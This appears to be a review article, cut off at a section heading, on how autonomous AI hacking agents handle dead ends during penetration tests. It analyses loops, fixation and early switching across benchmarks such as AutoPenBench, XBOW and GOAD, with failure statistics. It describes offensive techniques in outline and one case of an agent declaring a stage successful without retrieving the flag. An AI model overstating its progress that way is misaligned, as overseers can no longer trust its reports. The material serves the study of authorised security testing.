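# How AI hacking agents handle dead ends: loops, fixation and early switching

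## How a hacking agent decides what to try next

A hacking agent is a language model that runs security tools in a cycle of action and result, with little or no human help. Researchers and security companies build these agents to automate penetration tests, and usually evaluate them on hacking challenges and practice machines. During a run, the agent finds many possible ways in, most of which lead nowhere, so it must repeatedly decide whether to keep trying the current one. Some agents repeat an action that has already failed, or spend a whole run on variations of one bad idea. Others drop a good idea after a single error message. Studies often group these mistakes together, even though a rule that fixes one can easily make another worse.

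### Penetration tests and flags

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner authorises to find weaknesses before a criminal does. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* gives the usual order of work, following the US federal guide to security testing. Testers agree the scope, gather information about the target (reconnaissance), then scan it to map what an attacker could reach. The next step is exploitation, which means using a vulnerability to get in. Testers then check how much further an intruder could go, for instance by gaining administrator rights or moving to other machines, and write a report. Enumeration comes between scanning and exploitation, and means listing what each service exposes, such as accounts, folders, pages and software versions.

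In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organiser hides a short piece of text, the flag, where only a successful attacker can read it, which makes scoring easy. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) contains 33 such tasks for agents, each with at least one deliberately vulnerable system. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, point out that the designer of a challenge guarantees that a solution exists, whereas a real system may have no exploitable vulnerability. Persistence is therefore useful on a challenge in a way that it may not be on a client's network, where "nothing found" can be the correct result.

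Testers go through the phases repeatedly. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes them as combining breadth-first and depth-first search, surveying the target and then investigating particular weaknesses. Each new discovery can send them back to surveying.

### One turn

At each step, the agent in *AutoPenBench* writes a short summary of its instructions and everything that has happened so far. Using the summary and the latest result, it writes a thought about what to do next, and a separate model call turns the thought into one concrete action, such as a command. The harness (the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits) runs the action on a workstation inside a closed network and returns the output. The thought, action and output become part of the history for the next step. Gioacchini and colleagues separated the thought from the action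 because, when a single call produced both, the action did not always follow the thought.

In 2023, Deng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard for the next step, carried it out themselves and fed the result back. Newer harnesses remove the person and divide the work among model sessions. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran an autonomous successor of PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8. A supervisor session picks a task and an executor session carries it out, then ordinary program code checks the result against real tool output before recording it. The supervisor doesn't see the full history, only the open tasks, the four most recently closed ones, six recent observations and some supporting items. A finding from early in the run can therefore be in the database without affecting the next decision.

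The *AutoPenBench* cycle doesn't prompt the model to judge whether its current line of attack is still worth the effort. The prompt for the thought requests "only one reasoning step in response to the last observation". The model still makes that decision through its next action. It continues by trying the same weakness again, switches by acting against a different part of the target, or stops by giving a final answer. Pointing the model to the latest result probably tilts it towards continuing. The 2023 study by Deng and colleagues provides some evidence for this, as the models put too much weight on the most recent tasks in the conversation and neglected openings that earlier tests had exposed. The supervisor in the newer harness makes the choice more explicitly, since it must either select one task or propose that the job is complete.

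Agents can also stop too early. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) analyzes failure logs from VulnBot, an older multi-agent system. In several cases, the model declared a stage successful once it had worked out how an attack would go, without retrieving the flag. Lovelace and colleagues used a harness that guards against this by letting program code decide, based on evidence, whether the agent has finished.

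All these choices use up a limited budget. Gioacchini and colleagues allowed 30 steps for basic tasks and 60 for tasks with real published vulnerabilities; the shortest solutions they listed take between 3 and 19 commands. Lovelace and colleagues capped the supervisor at 30 or 40 decisions on their main targets and gave the executor two attempts at each task. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MazeRunner*, instead capped tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for, at 20 million per target. They argue that a time limit would have been unfair because scans and network delays vary so much. They also could not wait for the systems to finish, since such systems may keep generating tasks after useful progress has stalled.

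### Exploring and committing

An agent explores when it uses turns to gather information about the target, and commits when it uses them to follow one attack path, a series of steps that depend on one another. Computer scientists normally call committing "exploitation", but that word has another meaning in security.

Take an invented target, a small company's server, and an agent with 40 turns to get in. A scan turns up three openings:

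- A staff login page. Every password behind it is long and random, so guessing will never work. The page is a dead end, a path that cannot reach the goal from the agent's current position.
- A shared folder that anyone can read. One old backup among hundreds of files holds a password that also opens the server's remote login. Finding the password and using it takes 12 turns.
- An outdated print service with a published exploit. The exploit works about one time in three. A failed attempt crashes the service, and each attempt costs four turns, including the wait for the restart.

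The agent knows none of this. It has a page, a folder and a version number.

If the agent commits to the login page straight away, it guesses passwords for all 40 turns and fails. If it only explores, it lists what is on the server but never tries the password it found in turn 11. A rule between these extremes is to leave any path after *k* turns without success, but whether any value of *k* works depends on how long the successful path is. Suppose the agent fails at the login page and the print service before it tries the folder, where it needs 12 turns to succeed. It has spent 2*k* turns by then, so 2*k* + 12 can be at most 40 and *k* can be at most 14. But *k* must also be at least 12, or the agent leaves the folder before it uses the password. Limits of 12, 13 and 14 therefore work. If the folder path takes 14 turns instead, *k* must be at least 14 and at most 13, so no fixed limit works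 in this case.

The agent does not know how many steps each path will take. The 2026 study by Deng and colleagues attributes much of the wasted effort to agents being unable to tell a 3-step path from a 30-step one. Human testers don't know the length either, but they use what they find along the way. They move on after five failed exploits, for example, and keep working on a target once they have confirmed that it runs a vulnerable software version.

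Li and colleagues stress that a failed attempt does not prove a path invalid, and that an apparent success can lead into a "rabbit hole".

### Four ways to get it wrong

The agent tries a common default password on the server's login page, and the login fails. A few turns later, it tries the same password for the same account and fails again. This is a loop, in which the agent repeats an action or task with the same objective and no new information. Loops are the easiest mistake to catch because a program can compare actions, although someone still has to decide which actions count as the same. Lovelace and colleagues counted repeated discovery work in two ways. Their strict count covers tasks that exactly repeat an earlier objective, and their loose count covers every return to a part of the target the agent had already examined. They read the cases between the two counts by hand.

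An agent can get stuck without repeating itself if it varies the details of a failing tactic but keeps the same broader approach. This is called fixation. For example, an agent might try a list of common passwords, then a longer list, then the same lists with other usernames, then passwords made from the company's name. A check for identical commands would find nothing, yet the agent is still guessing passwords on a page where guessing cannot work. Lovelace and colleagues do not count a change of username, path, word list or command option as a different approach. They also acknowledge that deciding whether two actions share an approach takes human judgement, so any reported rate of fixation depends partly on that judgement.

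People easily confuse fixation with premature commitment, which means going deep into one attack path before learning enough about the alternatives. An agent that starts on the login page without opening the shared folder has committed prematurely on its first guess, before it could fixate, though it might still succeed by luck. An agent can also survey all three openings carefully, choose the login page for sensible reasons, and then fixate on it for the rest of the run.

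Early switching is the opposite error, in which the agent leaves an attack path that would have worked before giving it a fair test. Here the agent launches the exploit against the print service once, the service crashes, and the agent notes that the service is not vulnerable and moves on. The note causes most of the harm because it rules out a working path. If the agent had written "failed once, try again later", it would have lost four turns. Li and colleagues trace some early switching to misattribution, where the model links a failure to an unrelated task and so abandons a viable path.

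The last behaviour is over-decomposition, in which the agent splits the search into more and more small investigations without ever attempting an attack. It looks the most like diligence because each task differs from the one before and returns something new. The agent lists the shared folder, then each subfolder, then sorts the files by date, checks the print service's version by another method and maps the website's pages. It has opened the backup and recorded the password, but it never tries to log in. Lovelace and colleagues take the term from PentestGPT's maintainers, and the 2026 study by Deng and colleagues describes much the same thing as reconnaissance that never turns into exploitation.

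Any of these can end in a stall, where a run finishes with a sustained period of no new findings and no meaningfully different approach. Lovelace and colleagues identify stalls by reading the end of the transcript rather than by counting turns. Their statistics on reasoning exclude runs that were still making progress when the budget ran out.

Fixation and early switching are hard to label fairly because the label depends on facts the agent did not have. Three failures on the login page and three on the print service may look much alike in the trace (the recorded sequence of reasoning, commands and results), but leaving is right in one case and probably wrong in the other. A reviewer who has the solution can tell which is which.

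### When repeating is right

The print service shows why a ban on repetition would be a bad rule. If the exploit works one time in three, an agent that gives up after one attempt will abandon a working exploit two times in three. A working exploit would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, and six times in a row about 9% of the time. An agent that first gave the exploit a 50% chance of suiting this server should still give it about 23% after three failures. Each failed attempt gives the agent a little information, but retrying a refused password on the same login page gives it none, because the page will give the same answer every time.

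Timing is another legitimate reason to repeat a check. One *AutoPenBench* task involves a misconfigured scheduled job that runs with administrator rights. An attacker who has tampered with the job must wait for it to run, and until then the same check returns the same output.

Some database attacks require long series of nearly identical requests, because they extract a secret one small piece at a time from tiny differences in how the website responds. A crude loop detector would stop these attacks. Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the nine XBOW web challenges that their agent failed and found that four required extensive extraction of this kind, using delays in the response.

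Some attempts fail because the agent chose the right path but executed it badly. Gioacchini and colleagues found that their GPT-4o agent, once it had identified the application, usually picked the right published exploit but sometimes set the parameters wrongly. Those attempts needed a retry with corrected parameters. In Li and colleagues' system, a separate reviewer session decides after a failure whether the path is wrong, the execution was at fault (a wrong tool, a malformed command), or a prerequisite is missing. The agent switches paths only if the path is wrong. Otherwise it corrects the execution and retries, or goes to get the missing prerequisite.

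### Where researchers test this

Three test environments recur in this research, and they differ most in the length of their attack paths. The XBOW web challenges have the shortest. XBOW, a company that builds an automated security tester, commissioned 104 of them from penetration-testing firms and gave the firms only a list of vulnerability classes to cover, according to *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024). Deng and colleagues (2026) estimate that a solution typically takes one to three steps. In 2024, Waisman could say that no model had seen the challenges in training. This no longer holds, as Li and colleagues observed models recognising such targets and recalling the known solutions. An agent that remembers the solution doesn't have to choose between paths, so a high XBOW score from a recent model is weak evidence about how it handles dead ends.

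The PentestGPT machines are 13 practice computers from the training platforms Hack The Box and VulnHub. The agent has to get from a first scan to full control of each machine. Deng and colleagues assembled the set in 2023 and divided the work into 182 sub-tasks, so that a failed run still earns credit for the sub-tasks it completed. Walkthroughs for these machines are also public.

GOAD (Game of Active Directory) is a free practice network of Windows machines. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation. GOAD's creator, a penetration tester at Orange Cyberdefense who goes by Mayfly, says in Help Net Security's *GOAD* that the team needed somewhere to test a serious new vulnerability and train recruits. The second version, announced in Mayfly's *Game Of Active Directory v2*, has a parent domain, a child domain and a separate forest (a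 group of domains with its own administration), so an intruder has several boundaries to cross. A successful attack chains five to ten steps across several machines.

Runs take longer and cost more as the attack paths grow. The agent that Deng and colleagues built in 2026 needed a median of 12 model calls and about three minutes for an XBOW challenge, compared with 87 calls and 42 minutes for a PentestGPT machine. On GOAD, it needed 234 calls, three hours and $28.50.

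## Repeating the same action

An agent that makes a couple of hundred model calls in one run has many chances to repeat an action. To count loops automatically, researchers must define when two actions are the same, and their definitions have produced very different counts.

### What a program can count

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition of looping, though it studies general-purpose agents, not hacking agents. A step is a looping action if the agent made the same tool call, with the same arguments, and got the same result at any earlier step. A run loops if it contains at least one such step. A repeated call that returns a new result doesn't count.

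This rule counts the refused password on the invented server as a repeat from the second attempt on. It also counts a second identical crash of the unreliable exploit and repeated checks by an agent waiting for a scheduled job, so even a strict count includes some repeats that a good tester would make.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a joint report from government AI safety institutes, used another rule for hacking agents. They flagged a run if the agent called the same tool with the same arguments on three or more turns in a row, regardless of the output. This rule misses an agent that alternates between two useless commands, and it can flag an agent that is making progress. Their own example is an agent that typed an instruction to head north three times into an interactive session, which could be the correct route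 through a maze.

Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tasks instead of repeated commands. Their strict count (tasks with identical objectives) and loose count (every return to the same part of the target) can differ sharply.

Suppose two agents each get five tasks on the invented server. Agent A tries the same default password on the login page five times. Agent B lists the shared folder, lists its largest subfolder, sorts the files by date, searches the file names for the word "backup", and opens the backup. The strict count is four for A and zero for B. The loose count is four for both, because each agent went back four times to a place it had already been. Agent A is stuck, but agent B has found the password that opens the server. If B then spends another fifteen tasks on the folder without trying the password, its loose count rises to 19 and its strict count stays at zero. Its problem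 by then is over-decomposition rather than repetition.

Something similar happened when Lovelace and colleagues ran their newer system on a longer practice machine: the strict count was zero in all three runs, and the loose count was between 20 and 25. Both counts are correct, but a reader who saw only the loose one would conclude that the agent was stuck in a loop. The strict count can miss real repetition, because a script that matches objectives may treat an objective as new work if the planner rewords it.

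### The causes that Huang and colleagues assigned

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, compared six systems on 14 practice machines and challenges, most of them from Hack The Box and VulnHub. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were tested as single chat models. The other three systems, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, split the work among several modules that all run on GPT-4. Huang and colleagues used the public release of PentestGPT and rebuilt AutoAttacker and PenHeal from their published descriptions.

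Huang and colleagues labelled a system "stuck in loop" when it kept executing the same command or process without adapting its strategy. The rate was 50% for AutoAttacker and 0% for the other five systems. Four of the six systems used GPT-4 and only AutoAttacker looped, so the model alone can't be the cause. Something in AutoAttacker's harness, at least as they rebuilt it, made GPT-4 loop.

It is unclear what the 50% is a percentage of. The percentages for AutoAttacker's failure reasons add up to 251%, so they are not shares of one total. Each may be the share of attempts in which that problem appeared, with some attempts having several problems.

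Huang and colleagues then split looping by root cause:

- **No stop condition, 68%.** The chain of prompts doesn't define when a step is finished, so the system issues the step again.
- **No shared state between modules, 22%.** One module doesn't receive what another has already done, and orders it a second time.
- **A preference for "safe" steps, 10%.** The model falls back on familiar actions that are unlikely to produce an error.

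Huang and colleagues do not say how they assigned these causes or how many cases the percentages are based on, so the split is better read as their judgement than as a measurement.

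## Staying on an unproductive attack path

Premature commitment and fixation can both keep an agent on an unproductive path, but they need different remedies. Suppose two more agents attack the invented server, each with 40 turns. Agent C commits prematurely and guesses passwords on the login page from turn 2 to turn 10. It then has 30 turns left, and the folder path takes 12. Agent D surveys all three openings for six turns, then fixates on the login page for the remaining 34. Requiring agents to survey the target before attacking would save C a few turns but wouldn't help D, which already does so. A cap of ten failed guesses would leave D with 24 turns, which is enough for the folder path.

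Lovelace and colleagues do not count a new username, path, word list or command option as a new approach, so by their test all 34 of agent D's guessing turns belong to one approach. The test is less useful when a small change reflects a new idea. If D found an old password in the shared folder and typed it into the login page, the command would differ from a guess by a single word, but D would be acting on evidence. A reviewer could see the difference only by reading D's reasoning in the trace.

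### The 2023 trials

In the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, certified penetration testers had to follow the suggestions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard even when they could see a mistake, so the models chose the attack path. The models favored recent tasks and searched depth-first, seldom turning to another part of the target until they had exhausted the current one. This works badly on hard machines because they often contain what testers call rabbit holes, services that look vulnerable but offer no way in. None of the three models solved a hard machine.

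Deng and colleagues then coded the main causes of failure across 195 trials:

| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the context of the session | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Wrong commands | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scan results | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not build a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

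The counts of failure causes add up to 285 across 195 trials, so some trials had more than one cause. If no trial was counted twice under deadlock, deadlocks affected 45 trials, or 23%. Deng and colleagues define "deadlock" only as the point at which a session can go no further, so the 45 may include loops, fixation and runs where the model ran out of ideas. They also don't say how many trials each model had. GPT-4 had about half as many deadlocks as GPT-3.5, but it had fewer failures of nearly every kind. Deadlocks make up 13% of GPT-4's coded causes, 18% of GPT-3.5's and 16% of Bard's, so the gap is much smaller when measured by share.

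Deng and colleagues also compared the suggested operations with a walkthrough, a step-by-step solution to each machine, and counted those that were not in it. Password guessing accounted for 235 of the 404 operations in the four most common groups. The next largest group, exploits for known vulnerabilities, had 81. The models typically proposed guessing for any service that asked for a password. Deng and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from reports of real break-ins, many of which involve guessed passwords, but did not test this.

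GPT-4 proposed the most unnecessary guessing (92 operations) but had the fewest deadlocks, so a poor first idea did not always leave the model stuck. The walkthrough is also a harsh standard, because a tester without the solution would probably try a few common passwords too, and those tries count as unnecessary.

### Two hundred failed traces

Deng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown of failures. They ran five open-source systems (PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise, which specialises in Active Directory) on the XBOW challenges, the PentestGPT machines and GOAD. Each system ran with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Two researchers independently read 200 failed traces, 40 from each system, drew up categories from what they found, and settled disagreements by discussion.

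The failures fell into two groups. In a capability gap, the agent names the right attack but cannot carry it out, for example because it lacks a tool or writes a malformed command. In a planning failure, the agent has already used its tools successfully in the same run, so it has the means, but it plans the attack poorly. Capability gaps made up 42% of failures and planning failures 58%.

| Failure | Share of the 200 traces |
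|---|---|
| *Capability gaps* | *42%* |
| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| *Planning failures* | *58%* |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Premature commitment | 16% |
| Reconnaissance that never becomes an attack | 12% |
| Failure to link the steps of a long attack | 12% |

Premature commitment therefore accounts for about 32 traces. Deng and colleagues' definition fits agent C, but they explain the cause by describing agents that persist on unproductive paths indefinitely. The category seems to cover both agent C's mistake and agent D's. There is no separate category for an agent that surveyed the target properly and then fixated, so the 16% does not measure either mistake alone.

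The mix of failures changes with the length of the attack. On XBOW, 68% of failures were capability gaps, while on GOAD, which has much longer attack paths, 79% were planning failures. This is plausible, since an agent has few chances to go off course in a three-step challenge. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of capability gaps by giving PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. Their coding rule may account for some of the trend, though. They code a failure as planning only if there is evidence that the agent used tools successfully earlier in the run, and a long run gives it many more chances to do so.

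The overall split also depends on how many traces came from each test environment. Deng and colleagues say they sampled "proportionally across benchmarks" but don't say in proportion to what. It can't have been the number of targets, because XBOW has 104 of the 122 targets, and with that share of the traces, its capability gaps alone would have made up 58% of the sample. The reported total for capability gaps is 42%, so XBOW can have supplied at most 62% of the traces. Weighting the sample by targets would roughly have reversed the headline result and probably changed the figures for individual failures, including the 16%.

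Deng and colleagues don't give failure rates for individual models or say how many traces came from each. This is a serious gap, because they claim that planning failures have largely the same root cause whichever model the agent uses. On XBOW, the five systems solved between 27% and 39% of challenges with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. On GOAD, the four general-purpose systems took control of none of the five hosts with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5. GPT-5 failed less often, but we can't tell from the pooled traces whether it also left bad paths sooner. If most of the traces came from GPT-4o, the 16% describes a model that companies had largely replaced by the time the study appeared.

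### Falafel: 47 attempts at one password

Falafel is a practice machine that Hack The Box rates as hard. Deng and colleagues singled it out in 2023 because its database flaw resisted the usual automated tool. In the 2026 study, PentestGPT exploited that flaw and extracted the site's password hashes. A hash is a scrambled value that a website stores in place of the password. An attacker can recover a password by hashing many candidates and looking for a match.

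PentestGPT's first decision, to try password cracking, was sensible. Cracking runs on the attacker's own computer, takes few turns, and works whenever someone has chosen a weak password. The agent had also done some reconnaissance by then, so the choice wasn't obviously premature.

The agent then made 47 failed attempts with different word lists and different rules for altering the words. By the test that Lovelace and colleagues use, all 47 belong to one approach. The agent already had the data that showed the way in. The administrator's hash had a form that the site's code, through a careless comparison, treated as the number zero, so the site would accept any other password whose hash had the same form. The agent never reconsidered what the form of the hash meant.

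A rough calculation shows how much the failures should have lowered the agent's confidence that the password was guessable. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that it is, and each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a guessable password. The probability that the password is guessable falls to 26% after ten failures, 11% after twenty, and below 1% after 47. Real word lists overlap, so a late failure is weaker evidence than this calculation assumes. But a list that mostly repeats earlier candidates is also less likely to succeed, so overlap is no reason to continue.

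Deng and colleagues attribute the run to context degradation, saying that as the history of failed attempts grew, the model could no longer go back to the form of the hash. Alternatively, the model might not have recognised the flaw even if it had gone back. Their successor to PentestGPT did solve Falafel, but it had two advantages. It kept an estimate of difficulty that rose with each failure and pushed it to look elsewhere, and it could search a library that returned documentation on exactly this flaw when it asked about the hash. The comparison doesn't show which one mattered. A limit on attempts would have stopped the guessing, but the agent would still have needed to notice the hash or look it up.

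### Three stalled runs

Lovelace and colleagues examined fixation more closely, in far fewer runs. They tested the older PentestGPT harness with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. A person ran the commands and returned the output but made no decisions. The agent solved the easiest target, Metasploitable 2, in all five trials. It stalled in its only trial on a machine called Bob and in both trials on a machine called Tr0ll. For Bob and Tr0ll, they drew up 14-step checklists from published walkthroughs and credited a step only when the transcript contained direct evidence that the agent had completed it.

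On Bob, the agent completed 7 of the 14 steps. It got limited access to the server through a web page that runs commands, and then needed administrator rights. It found some commands that might provide them and spent roughly six cycles trying variations of that idea. The working route uses passwords stored elsewhere on the machine, which the agent never properly looked for. It also mistakenly treated the written description of a vulnerability as exploit code it could compile and run, which probably kept it on this path.

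The agent got further in the first Tr0ll trial, completing 9 of 14 steps. Tr0ll contains a file whose name is the password and whose text is a decoy. The agent found the file but took its contents for the password, then guessed passwords against the server's remote login for about ten cycles without ever trying the file's name.

This run exposes a weakness in the test for a new approach. Adding the file's name to the list of guesses would have solved that step, but a reviewer looking only at the commands would have seen one more change of word list. The agent had to revise its belief about which part of the file mattered, and this would hardly have changed the command. A harness that banned further guessing at the remote login would have blocked the correct answer too.

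In the second Tr0ll trial, which reached 7 steps, the agent spent about two-thirds of the run going back over the remote login service and a recording of network traffic as if it had never examined them. It then recovered an address hidden in a program. The address was a location on the website, but the agent took it for a position in the computer's memory and spent the rest of the run tracing it in a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program as it runs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the final failure to this misreading and to the agent not seeing the way forward, rather than to memory loss.

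Lovelace and colleagues found fixation in all three runs, but the runs did not all fail for the same reason. On Bob and in the first Tr0ll trial, the agent varied a failing tactic until the end. In the second Tr0ll trial, it fixated early and then tried something new that was based on a false belief. They conclude that the agent had already found information that pointed to a way forward but didn't act on it. They acknowledge that three runs by one model, in the weaker of their two harnesses, are weak evidence for a general claim, and that independent scoring would have strengthened the labels. Claude Opus 4.8 in the newer harness solved both machines in every valid trial, so there were no stalls to compare.

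### Fixation in late-2025 agents

Better evidence that fixation persisted after the older models comes from reverse engineering, a related skill in which an analyst works out what a program does without its source code. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues gave 24 reverse-engineering challenges from 2025 competitions to the versions of Claude Code, Codex CLI and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro available in December 2025. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge to find a secret text hidden in a program. When all three attempts failed, two reviewers independently labelled the causes.

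One label, "plan persistence", is close to fixation and means that the agent sticks to a bad or inefficient plan after repeated setbacks. The two command-line agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, attempted every challenge twice, once with and once without a decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into readable code. Counting these attempts separately gives 120 combinations of agent and challenge, of which 41 failed. At least 24 of those failures carry the plan-persistence label, often together with another. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of the three agents, had five failures, three of them with this label.

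Some of these plans were merely inefficient. Several agents used a technique that tries to work through every route a program can take, and kept using it after there were too many routes for the computer to handle. Other plans were based on false clues. One challenge included a decoy function that never runs, and several agents analysed it and worked out a wrong answer from it. Nishizaka and colleagues found that when a false clue led to contradictions, the agents tended to explain the contradictions away and keep relying on the clue.

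The decompiler's output made it look as if the program used the decoy. Claude Code failed this challenge with the decompiler and solved it in 11 minutes without it. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But the result is consistent with what happened on Tr0ll, where the agent kept working on a decoy file because of an early factual mistake. An agent that is sure a decoy is real has good reason to keep working on it, so reminding it to check that fact may help more than reminding it to try something else.

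### Long histories and recent failures

In 2023, Deng and colleagues offered an explanation based on attention, citing research showing that language models focus on the beginning and end of their input. In a penetration test, the end of the input is the latest attempt and its error message, so the model keeps working on that problem. Early findings sit in the middle or drop out once the conversation exceeds the model's input limit.

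This may not be the whole cause, because agents that keep a record of the plan outside the conversation also get stuck. In PentestGPT, built by Deng and colleagues, one model session maintains a tree of tasks with the status of each, while other sessions write the commands and condense the output. PentestGPT made the 47 attempts on Falafel, and Kimi K2.5 stalled three times in a harness that uses the same tree. One possible reason is that the tree leaves out what the agent needs. In the example that Deng and colleagues print, the whole history of password guessing against one service is a single line that marks it as failed. A tree like that can show the agent that a website remains untested, but it wouldn't preserve the odd form of a hash.

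Memory loss was probably not the main cause of the three stalls, since Lovelace and colleagues recorded lost context only in the second Tr0ll trial. They also tried to fix the older harness's memory by adding a small wiki of confirmed findings and dead ends, which the model read before each decision. But they ran this version only on Metasploitable 2, which the agent solved every time with or without the wiki, so the trials could not show whether it reduces fixation. The wiki nearly tripled the reasoning time per cycle.

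There is some direct evidence that long histories impair these models. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50 short penetration-testing instructions, each with a clear right answer, after padding the conversation with realistic tool output. Accuracy was 94% when the padding filled up to 40% of the context window, 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%. This shows that a model may miss an earlier clue when its history is long. However, the instructions told the models what to do, so the experiment did not measure whether a long history makes a model persist with a failing plan of its own.

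### Training that rewards finishing

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward usually depends only on completing the task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training reduces exploration in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. For each world, they listed the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should discover. They then put each agent into the world with no task, told it to explore for up to 100 steps, and measured how much of the list it found.

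Training on task rewards alone made two small models worse at exploring. Coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B also stopped exploring the household sooner, after about 12 steps on average instead of about 37.

Ye and colleagues then mixed in some training runs that rewarded coverage, one for every five that rewarded task success. In failed runs, repeated actions made up 63.4% of all actions for the agent trained on tasks alone and 24.9% for the agent with the mixed training. The first agent never recovered from an error in these runs, while the second recovered 20.1% of the time. Average task success for Qwen3-4B also rose with the mixed training, from 73.9% to 77.2%.

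This is good evidence that the choice of reward can produce a narrow, repetitive agent, but weaker evidence about fixation in hacking. In the failure that Ye and colleagues describe, the agent mostly repeats an invalid action, which is a loop, whereas Falafel's 47 attempts all differed. The models are also tiny by current standards. In the same worlds, Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the list and GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%. No one has reported that Anthropic trained Claude on these exploration rewards, so large models seem able to explore well without them, at least when told to explore and given no other goal.

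### Weak exploration in general

Hacking agents do have another goal, and must give up turns on a promising path to learn about the alternatives. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in a very simple setting. A model receives simple arithmetic questions and must pass each one to peer A or peer B. Peer A answers correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the model doesn't know this. Each round, it sees how often it has asked each peer and how often each was right. The prompt includes a reminder that a peer with few attempts may deserve another try. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs of 50 rounds.

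For comparison, they used a standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to options it has seldom tried. Each peer's score is its success rate plus √(ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of times the algorithm has asked that peer. Suppose that after four rounds A has answered one question, wrongly, and B has answered three, two of them correctly. A scores 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 and B scores 0.67 + 0.68 = 1.35, so the algorithm asks B. If B answers wrongly, its score falls to 0.50 + 0.63 = 1.13 while A's rises to 1.27, so the algorithm asks A next. UCB can therefore return to A after a bad answer, whereas a single crash was enough to rule out the print service on the invented server.

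The algorithm usually favoured A while still checking B. In most runs, the models instead settled on one peer within the first few rounds and gave it nearly all the questions. In many runs that peer was B, the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but still often settled on one peer. Qwen2.5-7B frequently gave almost every question to peer A even when Choi and colleagues lowered A's success rate to 10% and left B's at 50%.

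Choi and colleagues conclude that insufficient exploration is a fundamental limitation of current language-model agents. The coverage figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are evidence against so broad a claim, although the two experiments measure different things. A model might map an unfamiliar world thoroughly when told to, yet still settle on one approach too early when checking each alternative uses up a turn. Neither group tested the same model on both tasks.

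The lock-in also resembles premature commitment more than fixation. A model that settles on peer B gets a right answer half the time, so it regularly sees signs that its choice is working. PentestGPT, by contrast, saw 47 failures on Falafel and no successes. The closest match in the experiment is Qwen2.5-7B, which stayed with a peer that failed nine times in ten. Choi and colleagues identify it as the worst of the three models in this respect.

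Another experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-7B failed because it lacked a strategy or because it couldn't carry one out. When one peer succeeded 60% of the time and the other 40%, the model favoured the worse peer at the end of 50% of runs, the rate expected from choosing at random. Including the UCB formula in the prompt reduced this to 23.3%. When a calculator worked out the scores and the model only had to choose, the rate fell to zero. This small model could therefore follow a good estimate but could not reliably compute one. Attack paths are harder to score than these peers, whose answers were always either right or wrong. A path may take a dozen steps to yield anything, and a failed step can mean a wrong path, a wrong setting or bad luck.

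## Switching too early and never committing

An agent that treats every failed step as proof that it is on the wrong path has the opposite problem from agent D. It leaves the right path as quickly as the wrong ones, and its trace shows varied work that looks sensible. An agent can produce a similar trace if it names the right attack in its reasoning but then does something else, or if it keeps gathering information and never attacks.

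Three more agents on the invented server, with 40 turns each, show the difference:

- Agent E launches the exploit against the print service, sees the service crash and leaves for the shared folder. It finds the password there but mistypes the username when it logs in, decides that the password is out of date, and moves on to the login page.
- Agent F notes at turns 5, 16 and 29 that a folder like this often contains saved passwords. Each time, it goes off to check something else.
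- Agent G reads the whole folder, records the password and keeps cataloguing files until it runs out of turns.

Checks for loops and fixation would probably find nothing wrong with any of them, and agent E would do best on a measure of breadth. Li and colleagues used such a measure, adding *b* − 1 to an agent's score at every point where it opened *b* new branches. Agent E opens three branches from its starting point and scores 2. An agent that went straight to the folder and logged in would score 0. In their comparison, Li and colleagues' own system, MazeRunner, scored highest and also got furthest. But the score counts the branches an agent opened, whether or not the agent tested them properly.

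Telling these agents to explore more would make things worse. Agent E should have checked why the login failed, agent F should have opened the folder, and agent G should have tried the password.

### Leaving after a small error

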